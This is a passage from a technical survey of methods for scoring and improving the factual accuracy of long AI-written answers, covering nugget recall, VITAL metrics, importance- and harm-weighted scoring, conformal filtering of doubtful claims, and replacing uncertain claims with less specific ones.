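GPT-4o gave full credit less often than the assessors did, but it also rejected fewer nuggets. Instead, it judged more of them partly contained, a category the assessors hardly used. This lowers a system's strict scores by 8 or 9 points. If a partly contained nugget earns half credit, the gap shrinks to about 2 points (38.9% against 36.6%, and 35.4% against 33.4%), so the finding depends heavily on the use of strict scores.

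It also did not last in 2025, when the track used GPT-4.1 and longer questions. Pradeep and colleagues had warned that another model or prompt might behave differently. Upadhyay and colleagues published human and automatic grades for 20 runs, using the same 22 questions and the same edited nuggets for both. All 20 runs scored higher with the automatic grader, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.25 from human graders. The run with the highest automatic score of these runs received 0.50 from the automatic grader and 0.37 from human graders. An absolute score from one of these automatic graders, such as "half of the vital facts present", therefore means little until someone has compared that grader's scores with human ones.

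### One key fact removed or changed

The TREC evaluation tests whether automatic scores rank systems as people do, but doesn't show how far a score moves when an answer gets the main point wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly by planting errors in otherwise good answers.

The VITALERRORS dataset uses 6,733 queries from six existing datasets. Of these, 3,733 are open-ended, such as requests for a biography, and 3,000 have a single answer, such as how many planets are in the solar system. GPT-4o answered each query in a paragraph, then produced two altered versions of the answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false.

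One question asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The original answer opens by saying he was a leader of the Apache, specifically of a band of the Chiricahua Apache. The "missing" version omits that sentence. The "wrong" version changes the first "Apache" to "Sioux" and leaves the rest unchanged, so the sentence contradicts itself.

Wanner and colleagues scored all three versions with FActScore, the precision measure for long answers, and with nugget recall, using the strict All score from TREC.

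| Score | Type of query | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Open-ended | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| FActScore | Single-answer | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Nugget recall | Open-ended | 24.4% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| Nugget recall | Single-answer | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |

FActScore did not change when a fact was missing, as expected of a precision measure. It fell by only 5 or 6 points when the fact was false, even though the reader of a single-answer query now had the wrong answer. Nugget recall fell by 6 to 9 points when the fact was missing and by 1 to 4 when it was false. False facts may have lowered recall so little because traces of the correct fact, such as the second "Apache", remained in the answer.

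The falls in recall are less trivial in relative terms, at about 24% for open-ended answers and about 31% for single-answer ones. But the model usually deleted whole sentences when removing the key fact, so the answers lost much more than one fact. Open-ended answers shrank from an average of 29.0 claims to 20.0, and single-answer ones from 22.4 to 16.9. Some of the lost recall must come from the other deleted claims, so nugget recall is probably even less sensitive to a single missing fact than it appears from the table.

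### Scoring only the vital claims

Wanner and colleagues propose a set of metrics called VITAL. GPT-4o receives the query and the claims from an answer, and labels each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the query, regardless of whether it is true. The recall side uses the vital nuggets. Two of the metrics are ratios:

- VITAL precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer.
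- VITAL recall = vital nuggets that the answer contains / all vital nuggets for the query.

The other two measures give a yes or no for the whole answer. Wanner and colleagues call them response-level precision and response-level recall, but both flag errors, so a higher figure is worse. An answer gets the precision flag if any vital claim is unsupported, and the recall flag if any vital nugget is missing. The table gives the average ratios and the share of answers flagged.

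| Metric | Type of query | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL precision | Open-ended | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| VITAL precision | Single-answer | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| VITAL recall | Open-ended | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| VITAL recall | Single-answer | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Precision flag | Open-ended | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |
| Precision flag | Single-answer | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
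| Recall flag | Open-ended | 87.2% | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Recall flag | Single-answer | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

For queries with a single answer, the VITAL ratios are much more sensitive than the older scores to a false or missing key fact. A false key fact lowers VITAL precision by 24 points but FActScore by only 6, and a missing one lowers VITAL recall by 25 points but nugget recall by only 9.

For open-ended queries the improvement is small because the answers contain many vital claims, on average 11.3 out of 29.0. One false claim in 29 should lower precision by about 3 points, and one in 11.3 by about 9. The observed falls were 5 and 7 points. Single-answer responses had only 4.3 vital claims, so one false claim should lower VITAL precision by 23 points, close to the 24 observed. VITAL precision is therefore about as sensitive as any ratio over so short a list, and it loses that advantage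 when a third of the answer counts as vital. UCCR has the same weakness, because one dangerous error among 11 critical claims gives a rate of only 9%.

#### The flags as detectors

A yes-or-no flag cannot be diluted. The precision flag caught 89.5% of single-answer responses with a false key fact, and Wanner and colleagues present this as their best result. However, it also flagged 45.0% of the original answers. In an equal mix of original and falsified answers, two-thirds of the flagged ones would be falsified. If only one answer in ten were falsified, that share would fall to 18%, and a person checking the flagged answers would spend most of their time on unaltered ones.

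Some of those flags on the originals are not false alarms. GPT-4o makes real mistakes, and a true claim is also flagged when the reference documents don't cover it. Wanner and colleagues do not report how many flags had each cause, so the actual false-alarm rate could be well below 45%.

Omissions were harder to detect. The recall flag marked 68.1% of single-answer responses with a missing key fact and 54.3% of the originals, a difference of 14 points. For open-ended queries the difference was only 4 points, because 87.2% of the originals already lacked at least one vital nugget. With almost 10 vital nuggets per query, few one-paragraph answers contain them all. The precision flag marked fewer answers with a missing fact than originals (45.5% against 52.7% for open-ended queries), because deleting a sentence also removes any errors in it.

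Longer answers are also more likely to be flagged, even when their claims are equally reliable. If each vital claim has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the rest, an answer with four vital claims would be flagged 11% of the time and one with eleven would be flagged 28% of the time.

*ParseBench-2* (2026), which scores the conversion of page images into text, offers a compromise. It applies the full penalty to the first critical error on a page of any length and reduces the penalty for later ones on long pages. In its example, a page of 1,200 tokens (word fragments) contains five wrong numbers. The scale for text is 400 tokens, so each error after the first counts as 400/1,200, or a third of an error. The total is 1 + 4 × 400/1,200 = 2.33, which limits the page's score to 76.7 out of 100. By the same arithmetic, a single wrong number would lower that limit by about 10 points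 on any page. An evaluator of written answers could treat critical claims in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this against expert judgement.

### Recall weighted by importance

Labelling claims as vital or not ignores that importance is a matter of degree. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that decline steadily down a ranking of claims by importance, but kept them out of their main metrics because they doubted that each claim is strictly more important than the next. They leave open where the weights should come from.

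Jafari and colleagues calculate a weight for each fact on the list they extract from retrieved documents. An LLM judge rates the fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, r, and for salience, s. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added, with adjustable multipliers α and β:

importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. With α and β both set to 1, a fact rated 5 and 5 has an importance of 2, one rated 3 and 3 has 1, and one rated 2 and 1 has 0.25. If the list contains only these three facts, an answer that covers just the first has a plain recall of 1/3 = 0.33 and a weighted recall of 2/3.25 = 0.62.

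The relevance and salience ratings may largely measure the same thing. The paper describes relevance as how much a fact helps answer the query, and salience as how central it is to the topic. But the judge's instructions define salience as importance *for answering the query*, with a 5 for a fact whose absence would seriously harm the answer.

To see what models leave out, Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts for each query by importance and measured recall for the top fact, the top five and the whole list. Models covered the few most important facts fairly well and the rest less well. For the top fact, ranking by salience alone worked about as well as ranking by the combined score, while relevance mattered more for the full list. Low plain recall therefore partly reflects omitted details that many readers would not miss, provided that the judge's importance rankings match theirs.

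#### An F1 below both of its parts

In the published table of unweighted results, F1 is not always the harmonic mean of the listed precision and recall. The harmonic mean of two numbers always lies between them, but F1 is lower than both precision and recall in 12 of the table's 18 combinations of model and dataset. For biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the table gives a precision of 8.0%, a recall of 5.0% and an F1 of 4.0%.

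Jafari and colleagues calculate precision, recall and F1 for each answer and then average them, so the average F1 can correctly be lower than both average precision and average recall. This happens because an answer's F1 is closer to the lower of its two other scores when they are unequal. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, and another has the reverse. Average precision and average recall are both 0.55, but each answer's F1, and therefore the average, is 0.18.

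Calculating F1 from the average precision and recall instead would give the Llama biographies 6.2%. The choice of method can also change a ranking. In the published results for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beats the 70-billion-parameter one by 28.2% to 27.4%. It would lose by 32.9% to 33.0% if F1 were calculated from the averages. Both methods are valid, but the per-answer average is closer to what a reader experiences because it shows how often a single answer is both accurate and complete.

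### Vital to the question or harmful if wrong

The metrics above measure how much a fact matters to answering the question, not how much harm it does if it is wrong. Suppose somebody asks how the blood thinner warfarin got its name. The vital claim is that it was named after the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, and getting this wrong would hurt nobody. Now suppose the answer gets the name right but adds that warfarin is safe to take with aspirin, which is false in general and could lead to serious bleeding. A model following the VITAL instructions should label that claim less important because it is irrelevant to the question. VITAL precision would then be perfect, and the precision flag would not be raised.

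Kartáč and colleagues make this objection to VITAL when they explain their harm-weighted score for veterinary answers. They argue that clinical importance should not depend on what the user asked. Their score would penalise the aspirin claim heavily and a mistake about the name only slightly.

Omissions have the same problem. If somebody asks what warfarin is for, the vital nugget is that it prevents blood clots. A warning about bleeding is not needed to answer the question, so an assessor could reasonably mark it okay or leave it off the list. An answer without the warning would then have full vital recall, and the omission would not lower a harm-weighted precision score either.

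Ranking errors by importance can give the opposite order from ranking them by harm. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) scores long answers against weighted points, as an examiner would. In one of its two scores, points with missing key information mostly get no credit, while those with wrong information often get half credit, as a moderate error. That may be fair in an exam, but for a drug dose the order should usually be reversed, because a patient can look up a missing dose but may take a wrong one.

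Kan's results cannot show whether the difference matters in practice, because each question has only one claim. In a longer medical answer, the vital and critical claims would only partly overlap, so an evaluator would need to label claims by importance to judge omissions and by harm to judge errors.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes nugget lists with three categories: facts an answer must have, facts it should have, and content it should avoid, which lowers the score if present. An expert could list "safe with aspirin" as content to avoid for any question about warfarin. But someone has to think of the dangerous statement in advance, and models can invent ones that nobody expected.

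### Who decides what is vital

In the human part of the TREC evaluation, one NIST assessor labelled the nuggets for each question and then graded the answers to it. This kept the interpretation of each nugget consistent, but it meant nobody measured whether a second assessor would have called the same facts vital. In the automatic part, GPT-4o assigned the labels. On the two sets of questions that people also labelled, it marked 66% and 70% of its own nuggets vital, compared with 61% and 59% for the assessors.

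In the triangular-trade example, the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed about which nuggets were vital. The assessor started from a machine-written draft without importance labels and marked six nuggets vital. In its own list from the same documents, GPT-4o had marked three of those six okay, including the one about alliances with European traders. GPT-4o had also marked as vital the claim that rulers benefited from the trade, which the assessor marked okay. Each such difference changes the score, because strict vital recall ignores okay nuggets. This is one question, and the organisers do not report agreement on the labels across all questions.

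The labels in VITALERRORS have had less checking, and Wanner and colleagues report no human check of them. GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose the most important fact in each, removed or falsified it, labelled the claims by importance and judged whether they were supported. The high detection rate for single-answer queries may therefore partly reflect the consistency of GPT-4o's own judgments of importance. This matters little for a question like the number of planets, because almost anyone would pick the same fact, but it is a serious concern for biographies. Wanner and colleagues concede that there is no established ranking for whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. They also acknowledge that the labels may carry the model's biases. Jafari and colleagues likewise rely on an LLM's ratings and report no comparison with human ones.

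The veterinary study did at least compare models' harm ratings with experts' ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.763 with the experts' combined ratings. Removing the detailed description of each harm level lowered the correlation for Gemini 3.6 Flash from 0.732 to 0.663. The experts mostly chose the middle values from 2 to 4, while the models chose 4 most often and rarely gave a 5, which was reserved for direct harm to the patient. A rule that treated only claims rated 5 by a model as critical would therefore miss some critical claims.

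Because people disagree about importance, a single yes-or-no label may be the wrong thing to collect. Wanner and colleagues mention a proposal by Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) to ask several assessors and grade each nugget by how many of them call it vital. A nugget would count in full if all the assessors called it vital, and for less if they disagreed. This would take an hour or more of an assessor's time per question, which is a lot for 301 questions but feasible for a few dozen. That would be enough to show how often a model's vital labels match those of a majority of people.

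## Deleting doubtful claims under a statistical guarantee

The scores described so far grade finished answers. Developers can also use labelled claims to change answers before anyone reads them, by deleting the claims most likely to be wrong. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) decide how doubtful a claim must be to be deleted by using conformal prediction. This statistical technique uses past cases to set a threshold that new cases will fail no more often than a chosen rate. Their method limits how often a filtered answer contains any false claim, but it also deletes true claims, and at strict settings it often deletes the whole answer.

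### Setting the threshold

The method needs a set of calibration questions for which someone has labelled every claim in the system's answers as true or false. It then has four steps.

1. Give every claim a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
2. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim. If the system keeps only claims that score above the threshold, this is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
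3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. With n calibration answers and an accepted error level α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below that threshold, and have a model join the rest into readable text.

The guarantee is that

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, as if the new one had been drawn at random from a pool containing them all. It holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but poor scores lead to a high threshold, so many claims are deleted.

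Suppose there are nine calibration answers and α is 10%. The position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine answers' thresholds. A false claim survives only if the new answer requires a higher threshold than all nine. This happens one time in ten, because the new answer is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten.

Now suppose the nine thresholds are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90. The last comes from a calibration answer with a false claim that the system scored very highly. The threshold for new answers is therefore 0.90, and a new answer with claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40 keeps only the first. If the ninth calibration answer had needed a threshold of only 0.50, the new answer would have kept three more claims. The same 0.90 threshold applies to every later answer.

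With only eight calibration answers, the position would be 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth answer. The system would then have to delete every claim to meet the guarantee. For an error level α, the smallest workable set has 1/α − 1 answers, which is nine for 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular small set may do better or worse. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of answers without a false claim matched the target on average but varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that spread comes from testing on only 25 answers.

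### The trade-off in 2024

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering removed about half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For real Google queries, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For competition mathematics, it removed about a tenth of the claims and produced a similar gain.

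The deletions were spread fairly evenly, shortening most biographies instead of removing a few entirely. For example, a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching.

### Counting empty answers

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on systems that receive a document with the information needed to answer. The usual measure, empirical factuality, is the share of answers whose remaining claims are all true. An answer with no remaining claims counts as factual, so a filter that deleted everything would score 100%. Kan's definition of UCCR has the same weakness.

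Chen and colleagues therefore report several other measures:

- Non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is empirical factuality among the non-empty answers only.
- Power is the average share of an answer's true claims that survive the filter.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question.
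- Conditional sufficient correctness considers only the questions for which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient.

Power resembles claim recall, but its denominator contains only the true claims that the system originally made, so facts the system never mentioned do not lower it. Sufficient correctness detects a different failure, where the filter keeps nine of ten true claims but deletes the one that answers the question.

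If 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering and 60 are afterwards, sufficient correctness is 0.60 and the conditional version is 60/80 = 0.75. Chen and colleagues report that the conditional figure always matched or exceeded sufficient correctness, as it must, because the formula divides the same count by a number that is no larger. The size of the gap still reflects how often the original answer was already inadequate.

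Filters kept few true claims at strict targets with every scoring method tested. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Among Qwen3 scorers, the 0.6-billion-parameter model preserved sufficient answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter model. A much smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another matched or beat the language models on biographies, but it kept fewer true claims on mathematics.

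#### Separate figures for support and content

Chen and colleagues present most of these results as charts, but two later studies give clearer numbers. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from systems that search up to three times, using what they have found to write the next query. At a 95% target, between 95.80% and 97.20% of answers had no unsupported claim, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 55.60% to 76.03% without filtering. However, empty answers counted as successes, and only 9.70% to 51.40% of answers kept any content. Only 4.41% to 31.09% of claims survived.

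Their October study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), covers agentic RAG, in which the model controls whether the system searches again or stops. It reports non-empty answers, retained claims and full support separately. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split each 60 into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the combination that lost the most content at the 95% target and the one that kept the most non-empty answers. The last column is the non-empty rate times the full-support rate, so it is approximate.

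| Model and dataset | Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Fully supported, of non-empty answers | Non-empty and fully supported, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| | 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 62% |
| | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% | 43% |
| | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 66.8% | 67% |
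| | 80% | 86.3% | 75.5% | 78.0% | 67% |
| | 90% | 73.5% | 56.2% | 86.9% | 64% |
| | 95% | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% | 57% |

Filtering at the strictest target made GPT-6 Luna's remaining answers more reliable, but it cut the share of questions with a usable, fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%. For Llama, the same target lowered that share by about ten percentage points, which might be acceptable. A developer can't tell from the target alone which of these results to expect.

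The 95% target counts empty answers, which cannot be wrong, so fewer than 95% of the answers with content may be fully supported. For GPT-6 Luna, 89.1% of them were. If errors may affect 5% of all questions and only 17.2% of answers have content, the guarantee allows errors in up to 0.05/0.172, or 29%, of the answers with content.

A single calibration answer can greatly affect the results. With 30 calibration answers, a 92.5% target uses the second-largest threshold and a 95% target uses the largest. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several documents, raising the target from 92.5% to 95% cut the non-empty rate from 67.3% to 36.5%, while full support among the non-empty answers rose only from 91.5% to 95.2%.

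The method might keep more content with a better confidence score. Rehman and Yeh score a claim by how similar it is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the search query. Similarity is a weak sign of support, because a claim and its negation can both resemble the same passage. Each model also judged whether its own claims were supported, so the results depend on weak labels.

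### When the new answers are different

The guarantee can fail if new answers differ from the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on 50 hand-labelled GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could then fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and the drop was largest for mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. These methods were less dependable when other models wrote and scored the answers. A developer who changes the model therefore needs newly labelled calibration answers.

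Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose, and in mathematics it fell rapidly even at 10%. The guarantee fails easily here because one surviving false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a threshold removed 90% of the planted claims, and each claim passed or failed independently, an answer with five of them would be free of errors at most 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

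Planting false claims in the calibration answers as well helped only if there were enough of them. With 25% in the test answers, calibrating with 10% left factuality below the target, while calibrating with 25% brought it back to the target. But the higher threshold left many more answers empty. In practice, a developer would not know what percentage to plant.

Even with matching questions, the guarantee applies only to the labels. Two graduate students labelled 200 biography claims for Chen and colleagues and agreed on 73.0%. The model that supplied the study's labels agreed with each student about as often, on 76.5% and 77.0% of claims. An answer that passes under one student's labels may still fail under the other's, because one disputed claim is enough to change the result.

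### Guarantees adapted to the question

A guarantee that holds on average can fall well short for some subjects. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, set one threshold for eight subjects, with a target of 80% of answers free of false claims. For Gemma-3 12B, 87.7% of answers about films were free of false claims, but only 65.1% of answers about artworks were.

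They then trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the threshold should be. This brought films to 80.0% and artworks to 81.2%. The average distance from the target across the eight subjects fell from 6.45 to 0.85 points, and for Mistral 7B it fell from 3.60 to 0.87.

The adaptive filter made the protection fairer across subjects but saved little additional content. For Mistral, it deleted 82.0% of the correct claims, compared with 82.2% for the single threshold. It mainly moved deletions from subjects with too much protection to subjects with too little.

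Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, also provide guarantees for separate groups of questions, such as different medical areas. Their system can lower the guaranteed probability to keep more of an answer. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly everything. The adaptive system lowered the stated probability to 63% and kept almost the whole answer.

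Across the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues aimed to keep at least 70% of each answer's claims. The stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. They also combined four confidence scores into a better one, which raised average claim retention from 24% to 39% with the error level fixed at 10%.

Reporting a 63% probability that every claim in the answer is supported is more honest than guaranteeing a fixed level that the system can meet only by deleting the answer. But this leaves a 37% chance that at least one claim is unsupported, and the reader can't tell which one. That risk may be acceptable for holiday ideas, but it is hard to defend for vaccine advice.

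### Keeping dependent steps together

Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. The ordinary filter deleted the second calculation but kept the step that used it.

In their method, GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it relies on. The filter can keep a step only if it also keeps everything that step relies on, and it calibrates its threshold on these groups of linked steps. This makes the guarantee stricter because each remaining step must follow from the question, accepted facts and earlier remaining steps.

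On mathematics problems, this method reached 90% factuality under the stricter definition while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Applying the ordinary filter first and then deleting steps with missing support also produced coherent answers, but it exceeded the factuality target and deleted more than necessary.

The shortened solutions were also a more useful starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave them back to GPT with the original problem and asked it to fill in the gaps. At an error level of 5%, GPT's error rate was 10%, compared with 26% when it started from ordinary filtered solutions and 28% when it started from nothing.

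An error-free solution may still lack a final answer. At an error level of 10%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same rate as with the ordinary filter. The method also needs text with a chain of reasoning; for biographies, the graphs made no sense and sometimes contained loops.

### Any error or a critical one

The standard guarantee treats minor and critical errors alike, and it counts an answer as a failure whether it contains one false claim or ten. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a variant that requires only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims to be true, and *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters image descriptions, controls the share of false claims among those that remain. Both still give minor and critical claims the same weight.

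Deleting a true claim can also cause a serious error. In the earlier leaflet example, the dose for patients with kidney disease is half the usual dose. Suppose an answer correctly states the usual dose and this exception as separate claims. If the exception has a lower confidence score, the filter may delete only the exception. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer counts as a success, but a kidney patient could take twice the safe amount. The dependency graph would not necessarily prevent this, because the usual dose does not logically follow from the exception.

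In principle, a developer could restrict the guarantee to critical claims. The method of Cherian and colleagues works with any error measure that is zero for an empty answer and never rises when the filter deletes a claim. A measure that is 1 if the answer contains an unsupported critical claim and 0 otherwise meets both conditions. UCCR fails the second because deleting a supported critical claim can raise it. For example, if one of four critical claims is unsupported, deleting a supported one raises UCCR from 1/4 to 1/3. *IntroConformal* measures error as the share of claims that are false, which can also rise after a deletion, and it uses a calibration method that allows such increases.

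Restricting the guarantee to critical errors could save a lot of content. In the example with nine calibration answers, suppose the false claim that scored 0.90 was a publication year, and the only false critical claims scored 0.20 and 0.35. The threshold would then be 0.35, and the new answer would keep all five of its claims instead of one. It might also keep some minor errors.

The error level would also have to be much lower than 5% or 10%. If only 3% of unfiltered answers contain an unsupported critical claim, they already meet a 5% limit without any deletions. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration answers, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999. Labelling these answers well would probably take experts. With only the minimum number of answers, one confidently stated error would again set the threshold.

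None of the claim-filtering studies above applies such a restriction. Cherian and colleagues come closest when they suggest a stricter error level for high-stakes questions, but every error in the answer would still count.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to medical summaries. The system flags doubtful sentences for a clinician instead of deleting them, so no summary becomes empty. One guarantee limits the probability that a summary contains any unflagged, unsupported sentence, however minor. The method distinguishes important content only when checking for omissions. At a 15% limit, the system flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, and caught 83% to 95% of the sentences labelled unsupported.

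A separate guarantee in CARE limits the share of important omissions that the system fails to point out. Meeting it can create a lot of work. On three of the five datasets, the system flagged 62% to 72% of the sentences in the source documents for clinicians to review.

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, offer a guarantee for recall in summaries made of sentences copied from a document. The user chooses what share of the important sentences a summary must keep, and how often it may fall short. With nine calibration documents and a 10% error level, the threshold is the smallest of the nine documents' values, instead of the largest, as it is for removing errors. Providing both guarantees with a single score would require a threshold high enough to remove errors and low enough to keep important content, and such a threshold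 may not exist.

Guarantees that account for severity exist for other kinds of output. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) measures how serious each mismatch is between the recommended and correct medicines, and *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests separately for severely harmful actions when a program classifies medical images. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) gives more weight to serious diseases that a diagnostic system omits from its list of possibilities. These systems choose from fixed lists of medicines, actions or diseases, so experts can rate the harm in advance. A system that writes prose can make a claim that nobody has rated, so it would have to estimate the harm as well as the chance of error.

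## Replacing a doubtful claim with a less specific one

A filter that deletes doubtful claims keeps or removes each claim whole, although often only one detail is in doubt. If a biography gives a birth date of 4 August 1899 and the system has high confidence only in the decade, deleting the claim loses the decade too. The system could instead write "born in the 1890s". A count of kept and deleted claims would not capture this edit, because the claim is neither kept intact nor deleted.

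Adding "probably" to a doubtful claim is a poor substitute for making it less specific. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) points out that a reader of "probably March 10, 1879" can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

### Full, partial or no credit

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, studied this problem with short factual questions. When they asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's date of birth several times, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year is correct in all three, but an evaluator who accepts only the exact date would also reject the answer "1958".

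Their dataset has 12,452 questions, each with correct answers listed from most to least specific. An answer that matches any level counts as accurate. A separate informativeness score is exp(−λ(i − 1)) for a match at level i, so the most specific answer scores 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, a match at the second level scores 0.61 and one at the third scores 0.37.

Recall depends on whether a less specific claim counts as retained. Suppose a reference list has five usable claims about a person, one of which is that they were born in London. An answer that states three of the others, omits one, and says "born in England" has a recall of 4/5 if the less specific claim counts and 3/5 if it doesn't.

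| Credit for "born in England" | Recall |
|---|---|
| Full (1) | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Partial (0.6) | 3.6/5 = 0.72 |
| None (0) | 3/5 = 0.60 |

If the system had deleted the birthplace, recall would be 0.60 under every rule. "England" therefore gets the same recall as a deletion if it earns no credit, and the same recall as "London" if it earns full credit.

Less specific answers can replace many refusals. Yona and colleagues tested two methods on a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, and both cut wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", it withheld up to 20% of answers. Sampling several answers and stating what they had in common withheld only 7%, and 20% of the answers were correct but less specific, compared with 5%.

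### Selective abstraction

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend the idea to long answers. Their method, selective abstraction, has four steps after the model writes a draft:

1. The model splits the draft into claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of increasingly general versions. "Born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland", then "born in Europe". Each version must follow from the one before.
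3. It rates its confidence in each version, using the original claim's rating as a starting point.
4. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or omits the claim if none qualifies. The model then joins the results into readable text.

Goren and colleagues checked 582 of the generalising steps by hand and found that in 96.2% of them, the new claim was less specific than the previous version and followed from it.

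They score the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possible subjects:

I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. A claim carries more information when it fits fewer people, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone, such as "is a person", scores zero. Coverage is the total information in the edited answer divided by the total in the original.

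By this measure, "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information in "born in London", which would make recall 0.74 in the example above. The 70% figure may be too high, since almost seven times as many people fit the less specific claim. The database counts are also rough. In 500 test cases, coverage based on them differed by 0.135 on average from coverage based on an AI agent's web research.

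Coverage includes the information in false claims, so removing an error lowers coverage even if no correct information is lost. Neither coverage nor power accounts for useful facts missing from the draft.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 LongFact prompts. They defined risk as the share of claims that a fact-checking agent could not support from Wikipedia. They compared methods by the area under the curve of risk against coverage, where a smaller area is better. The table shows averages over the models, with areas multiplied by 100.

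| Prompts | Claim deletion | Selective abstraction | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47.19 | 38.50 | 20.7% |
| LongFact | 25.77 | 22.13 | 13.2% |

Another baseline let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of versions. Selective abstraction improved on it by only 7.1% for biographies and 8.3% for LongFact. Much of the advantage over deletion therefore seems to come from having any less specific version of the claim. None of the seven baselines abstained from the whole answer.

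gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 69.8% of claims were unsupported. A threshold of 75 reduced this to 38.2%, with coverage of 68.2%, and replaced a full birth date with "the 1890s". The text still said that Cukor died in 1993, ten years too late, because the method cannot catch errors that the model is confident about. At a threshold of 98, the biography included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult", and 16.7% of claims were unsupported, with coverage of 17.9%.

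### Choosing between fine, coarse and omitted

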